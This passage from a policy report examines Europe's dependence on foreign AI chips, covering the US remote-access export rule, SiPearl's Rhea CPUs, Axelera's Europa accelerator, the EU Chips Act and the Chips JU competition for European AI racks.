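The EU has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. The Commission signed its declaration in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that the Commission describes the declaration as a political statement that is not legally binding. It also relays French criticism that the alliance is an attempt to "colonize Europe" and conflicts with the EU's goal of depending less on foreign suppliers.

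In November the US proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to its vague definitions and feared it would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They also disagreed with the US over the term "superintelligence", which the Trump administration now uses in official documents instead of "artificial intelligence".

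### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a data centre could legally rent American chips to Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy them. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes this gap.

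The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres "wherever located", including those in the EU. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide on applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

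"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 1% of the smaller class of Gigafactory. A Chinese carmaker could rent 500 H100s from a Gigafactory (7.9 million TPP) without anyone needing a licence, but renting 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) would require one.

Splitting the work between sites may not keep the carmaker under the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if their operator networks them to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A Gigafactory could fall under this rule because it can consist of several sites, even in different countries. If the carmaker rented 500 H100s at one linked site and 300 at another, the total would be about 12.6 million TPP, just over the limit.

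A Gigafactory with customers worldwide would have to find out who ultimately owns each company that rents a large amount of computing power. Even a company based in Europe may have a Chinese owner. Volvo Cars, for example, has its headquarters in Sweden, but its majority owner, Geely, is Chinese. If a large cloud company ran part of the Gigafactory and rented it out again, the operator would also need to know enough about that company's customers to be sure they stayed below the limit.

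These checks must continue after the chips arrive, because the rule also applies if a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies, even if its current operator took no part in the original purchase. Data centres that already provided such services before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports. BIS can also put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. A Gigafactory could hardly ignore that threat, since it needs new chips for its second phase and to replace broken ones.

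For most European projects, the rule's immediate effect will probably be more paperwork, because the Gigafactories are meant mainly for European users and their operators already have to screen customers under the EU tender. But the rule weakens one of the main advantages of European operation. Operators still choose their customers, but they now need American permission to serve some of them, even when the computer, the operator and the customer's offices are all in the EU.

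The details could still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of counting linked sites to be important issues. Both deadlines for Gigafactory bids fall within three weeks of that date, so bidders may have to plan without knowing the final terms.

### Further controls under discussion

The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration had promised a replacement in May 2025, but BIS has not introduced new worldwide caps. It now requires licences for advanced AI chips going to five more countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) because it fears that buyers there will pass them on. American companies can avoid the requirement by reporting their shipments. A European cloud company building a data centre in Singapore would therefore need a licence that an American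 competitor there might not need.

None of the five is in the EU, but the US Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it may impose licence requirements or import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. An EU country could therefore lose its unrestricted access even without a new version of the Diffusion Rule.

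Congress may go further. According to Introl, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to close the same gap in cloud rentals. A law would be harder to reverse than the BIS rule, which a future administration could withdraw as the Trump administration withdrew the caps. In early December 2026, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

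## European processors and the Chips Act

European companies and research institutes formed the European Processor Initiative (EPI) in 2018, with EU funding, to design chips for European supercomputers. Its CPU is built around processor cores from Arm, a British company controlled by Japan's SoftBank. Its accelerators are based on RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor can carry out) that anyone may use without paying a licence fee. The CPU is now reaching its first customer, but none of EuroHPC's large computers uses an EPI accelerator.

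### Rhea1

The French start-up SiPearl grew out of EPI and designs the CPU, Rhea1. It originally planned to have the chip ready in 2021. It sent the finished design to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out, only in mid-2025, according to heise's *Europe's first HPC ARM processor lands at TSMC*. SiPearl switched on the first sample on 13 May 2026 and began twelve weeks of checks. In September it delivered samples to Bull, which started building them into JUPITER, according to ServerNews' *SiPearl поставила первые образцы европейского серверного процессора Rhea1 для суперкомпьютера JUPITER* (2026).

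SiPearl promised general availability of Rhea1 by the end of 2026, but on 4 December this was still only a plan, according to Peddie (2026), in *Europe builds its own AI server*. Even if SiPearl meets the date, few customers will be able to buy the chip. Rhea1 needs HBM2E, an older type of high-bandwidth memory that is now very hard to get, so SiPearl will make a limited run for selected clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *SiPearl's long-awaited Rhea CPU finally gets in the lab*. Peddie also writes that Rhea1 already powers JUPITER's CPU section, but this is probably premature because the section needs more than 2,600 chips and Bull had only the first samples ten weeks earlier.

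Part of the delay came from building a company and a chip at the same time. SiPearl cancelled a deal with a contract designer and set up five teams that had never worked together, in France and Spain. Byrne's *SiPearl Targets European Supercomputer* notes that the company also changed the specifications considerably during development. Tom's Hardware calls a development cycle of more than five years unacceptable but credits SiPearl with a first version that worked without a redesign. SiPearl wants to cut the cycle to about 18 months.

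Rhea1 has 80 Arm Neoverse V1 cores, 64 gigabytes of HBM2E memory in four stacks, and four channels for ordinary DDR5 memory. TSMC makes it with its 6-nanometre process, an improved version of its 7-nanometre technology. These names refer to manufacturing generations, and a smaller number generally means more transistors fit on a chip. AMD planned to ship 2-nanometre server CPUs in 2026. Rhea1's core design dates from 2020, and three generations of stacked memory have followed HBM2E. Rhea1's best feature is its memory bandwidth, which helps with simulations that spend much of their time waiting for data, such as those of air or water flow.

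The Jülich Supercomputing Centre expects its 2,600 or so Rhea1s to provide a little over 5 petaflops, according to heise's *Europe's "most complex server processor" is running* (2026). JUPITER as a whole exceeds one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops:

5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

Each Rhea1 therefore adds about 1.9 teraflops, or trillion calculations per second. Each of JUPITER's roughly 24,000 Nvidia modules adds about 42.

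The gap is this wide because Rhea1 is a CPU and doesn't replace Nvidia's GPUs. JUPITER would have needed just as many GPUs even if SiPearl had delivered on time. The Next Platform's *With Money And Rhea1 Tapeout, SiPearl Gets Real About HPC CPUs* argues that Europe can certainly create its own server CPU but has no practical alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, except perhaps AMD's.

### Security and foreign suppliers

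In *The most complex processor ever designed in Europe*, SiPearl advertises Rhea1 as free of backdoors and kill switches. A backdoor would give someone secret access to a computer, and a kill switch would let them disable its processor remotely. heise points out that nobody has found a kill switch in processors from companies like AMD and Intel. This doesn't prove that none exists, since outsiders can't easily inspect a chip with tens of billions of transistors. But it makes SiPearl's claim a weak reason to choose Rhea1, especially as buyers have to take the company's word for it. The US government can also stop future deliveries through export controls, without using a kill switch.

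A European CPU gives only partial protection against that. Arm licenses the cores to SiPearl, the American company Synopsys supplies other ready-made parts of the design, and TSMC manufactures the chip in Taiwan. SiPearl also turned to Taiwanese manufacturers to build servers around it (Wang and Chen, 2026, *SiPearl turns to Taiwan ODMs to bring Rhea-based servers to market*). But SiPearl controls the product's development and support, and European law governs the company. A European customer would therefore have a supplier whose priorities are closer to its own but that still needs Arm and TSMC.

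### Rhea2

SiPearl's next CPU, Rhea2, should be much more modern but will rely more on Taiwanese design work. In 2024, SiPearl's roadmap still had Rhea2 arriving in 2025, according to RISC-V International (2024), but the company now hopes to tape it out in 2027. SiPearl is developing the underlying platform, Mobius100, with Alcor Micro, part of Taiwan's Egis Group. The partners aim for engineering samples in 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Egis and SiPearl Target 2027 Engineering Samples for M100 CPU* (2026).

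LeMagIT's *Processeur 100% européen* (2026) reports that Rhea2 will be based largely on Alcor Micro's design, which already uses Arm's newer Neoverse V3 cores. This could save SiPearl time, but it weakens the claim that the chip is a European design. Schilling's *SiPearl Rhea2* reports that the chip will have 140 cores and no stacked memory. SiPearl will avoid the stacked-memory shortage that limits Rhea1 but lose some of that chip's bandwidth advantage, although faster DDR5 should make up part of the difference.

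Rhea2 is scheduled too late for the Alice Recoque supercomputer, which is due in 2027. Unless SiPearl can supply early chips, the machine's Rhea2 partition may arrive about a year after the rest.

### European accelerators

A competitive accelerator would do far more than a CPU to reduce reliance on Nvidia, but Europe is further from having one. EPI's accelerator, EPAC, has remained a research chip. Its first version, made on a 22-nanometre process, ran programs in 2021, when Nvidia was already selling 7-nanometre GPUs.

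EuroHPC JU has continued the RISC-V work since 2025 through a project called DARE (Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe). The Barcelona company Openchip is developing a vector accelerator for DARE, which is a chip that applies one instruction to many numbers at once. The Dutch company Axelera AI is developing Titania, an inference chip for data centres, with a grant of up to €61.6 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Axelera AI Secures up to €61.6 Million Grant*. Axelera plans to start producing Titania in the third quarter of 2027.

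Axelera already sells an earlier inference chip, Europa. The company promised to ship it in the first half of 2026, according to a launch text published by Semicon Leaders Asia. Shipping began on 15 September. Axelera rates the chip at 629 trillion INT8 operations per second with a power budget of 45 watts. That is about 14 trillion per watt, compared with about 3 trillion for Nvidia's H100. Both figures are based on manufacturers' ratings, and real programs usually run more slowly.

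Europa's weakness is its memory. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a typical language model has to read all its parameters from memory. The largest model Europa supports has 32 billion parameters, or 32 gigabytes at one byte each. Europa can read 200 gigabytes per second, so for a single user it could produce at most about six tokens per second:

200 / 32 ≈ 6

An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, which would allow about 100 tokens a second. The H100 and Europa can both produce more in total by serving several users at once, because they can use each parameter they read for several requests. Europa is better suited to small models and image recognition, where its low power use matters more.

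In the Gigafactory tender, Europa would count as about 0.03 H100s based on its INT8 rating alone, so a bidder would need roughly 770,000 Europa chips to reach the lowest Phase 1 minimum.

On 3 December 2026, SiPearl and Axelera announced a server that combines one Rhea1 processor with four Europa chips. They promised the first systems within days and wider sales from 2027, but have not published a price. A hospital or ministry could use the server to run trained AI models on its own premises. According to Jon Peddie Research, SiPearl is also planning an inference rack with Semidynamics, which will supply the RISC-V accelerators.

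The Æther consortium wants to put SiPearl's and Axelera's chips into two Gigafactory campuses near Strasbourg. Harold warns in *Europe's AI sovereignty dream gets a data center address* that combining European components is not the same as full independence in chip architecture. Æther would need other accelerators for large-scale training, because Axelera designed its Europa chip for inference.

### What the 2023 Chips Act paid for

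The EU's Chips Act came into force in September 2023 as part of an effort to double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, but the EU still accounts for less than 10% of production. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) reports that the law has created competence centres, an early version of a shared design platform and five pilot lines, where companies and researchers can try out new manufacturing methods. It also credits the law with over €52 billion in commitments to factories from governments and companies.

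Little of this helped Europe make AI chips. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, for example, will produce chips of 12 to 28 nanometres, mainly for cars and industry. Intel planned a more advanced factory in Magdeburg but cancelled it in 2025. The European Commission says the EU still depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips.

European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) faults the 2023 law for concentrating on very large factories and doing too little for advanced design, packaging and industrial demand. Building an advanced factory in Europe would not have been enough, because Nvidia chooses who makes its GPUs. The plant would also have needed orders from Nvidia or from a European designer with a comparable product.

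### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

The Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026. It would keep the old law's three pillars (research and capacity, security of supply, and crisis response) but do more to find customers for European chips. Public buyers could consider security of supply as well as price when buying equipment containing chips for essential services or critical infrastructure. This would be optional, so the effect would depend on how many chose to pay more for a safer supply.

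The Commission's top priority is a factory for leading-edge chips, which would be the first in the EU to combine their production with advanced packaging. Packaging matters for AI because manufacturers increasingly build large processors from several smaller chips, called chiplets. The Commission suggests pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. Operators should already have bought the accelerators for the first phase of the Gigafactories by then.

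The proposal went to the European Parliament's industry committee, and Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text before it becomes law. In November, European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) examined the Commission's impact assessment, which lists weak demand for advanced chips made in the EU as one cause of the problem. The review criticised the assessment for setting no operational objectives, which will make it harder to judge later whether the law has worked.

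Chip designers may get some help sooner. A new €525 million initiative under the Chips Act targets chip design start-ups, according to Euronews' *Europe is betting €525 million on chip design start-ups* (2026). European companies earn less than 1% of global chip design revenues. The money is about four times the €130 million that SiPearl raised in its main funding round, so it could support several young companies but not a rival to Nvidia.

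### The Chips JU competition

The Chips JU, the EU body that funds semiconductor research and pilot projects under the Chips Act, is running a competition to get European AI chips into data centres. Applications for the first grants closed on 23 September 2026. The dates below assume the planned start in early 2027 and the indicative length of 42 months.

| Stage | Approximate dates | EU money |
|---|---|---|
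| Chip demonstrators and benchmark | 2027 | €10 million |
| Complete racks | late 2027 to spring 2029 | about €60 million |
| Purchase and installation | spring 2029 to mid-2030 | €70 million, including up to €10 million for evaluation and administration across all stages |

In the first stage, up to ten teams each get about €1 million. Every team must include a chip designer established in the EU that owns the design and has already taped it out at a commercial foundry, which can be TSMC. The grant therefore helps pay for a circuit board, software and testing, but not for designing the chip. Teams have six months to build a working demonstrator.

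A group of buyers then spends two months testing the demonstrators on identical workloads. It measures speed, energy use, software quality and value for money, among other things. The Chips JU uses the results to award an "AI Compute Excellence Label" to the best performers.

Only teams with the label can apply for the second stage, in which they turn their demonstrators into complete racks by adding power, cooling, networking and software that spreads work across many chips. This stage will be a harder test of whether they can compete with Nvidia's racks. Ceccarelli gives the example of four teams with about €15 million each.

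In the last stage, the buyers purchase small clusters of several racks and work with the suppliers to improve them on site. The buyers must include at least one public operator of an AI Factory and two European cloud companies, so European designers would gain public and commercial customers.

Buyers in the Chips JU's competition see test results before they order anything, which avoids a problem that EPI had with Rhea1. EuroHPC JU (2023) announced a contract for JUPITER that included this SiPearl CPU almost two years before the chip's tape-out, and Jülich then had to wait for it.

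The EU expects to contribute about €140 million to the whole competition, around 3% of the €4–5 billion cost of one Gigafactory. Member states could double the public money to €280 million, or about 6%. This may be enough to show that a European rack works, but it can't pay for the large production runs that lower the cost of each chip.

The competition also comes too late for the first Gigafactories. If EuroHPC JU signs contracts in 2027, those sites must open by 2028 or 2029, around the time the buyers would be ordering their first European racks. The winners would have a better chance in Phase 2, though the Gigafactory tender only encourages bidders to consider European chips for that phase.

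### A full European stack or a stronger position in the global one

Ceccarelli presents the Commission's case for European hardware and software at every level from chip design to complete racks. If Europe depends on a few foreign suppliers, they can raise prices or lock customers in, and foreign governments can block exports. European designers also need customers to grow, and the AI Factories and Gigafactories could be those customers.

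Cytera (2026), in *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, published by CEPA, argues that Europe should support computing capacity rather than build a "semiconductor fortress". No country can reproduce the whole supply chain, which combines American design, Dutch lithography, Taiwanese manufacturing and Japanese materials. Cytera thinks Europe should make itself indispensable through existing strengths such as ASML's machines and the Belgian research centre imec. In February 2026, imec opened NanoIC, a €2.5 billion pilot line where companies can test technology for future chips before paying for mass production. Cytera also wants Gigafactories to use open software and avoid relying on a single supplier, but sees a bigger danger in subsidising a computer that has too few paying users.

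Rhea1 supports Cytera's point that catching up is difficult, since SiPearl needed five extra years to produce a CPU with outdated technology. But being indispensable protects Europe less than it seems to. Europe could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, but withholding them would also hurt Europe, because TSMC needs them to make the chips that European data centres buy. The United States has influence over ASML too, and the Dutch government has already restricted the company's sales to China under American pressure.

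The Commission's plan has a different gap in that its competition covers every step from the chip's design to the finished rack except the chip's manufacture. A good European accelerator made by TSMC would, like AMD's chips, weaken Nvidia's hold on the market but leave Europe exposed to a crisis in Taiwan and possibly to US export law.

The Commission's planned spending is much closer to Cytera's position than its language is. It hopes to invest up to €10 billion of public money in Gigafactories that will probably run mostly on American chips. That is about 70 times what the EU plans to spend on the competition for European chips.
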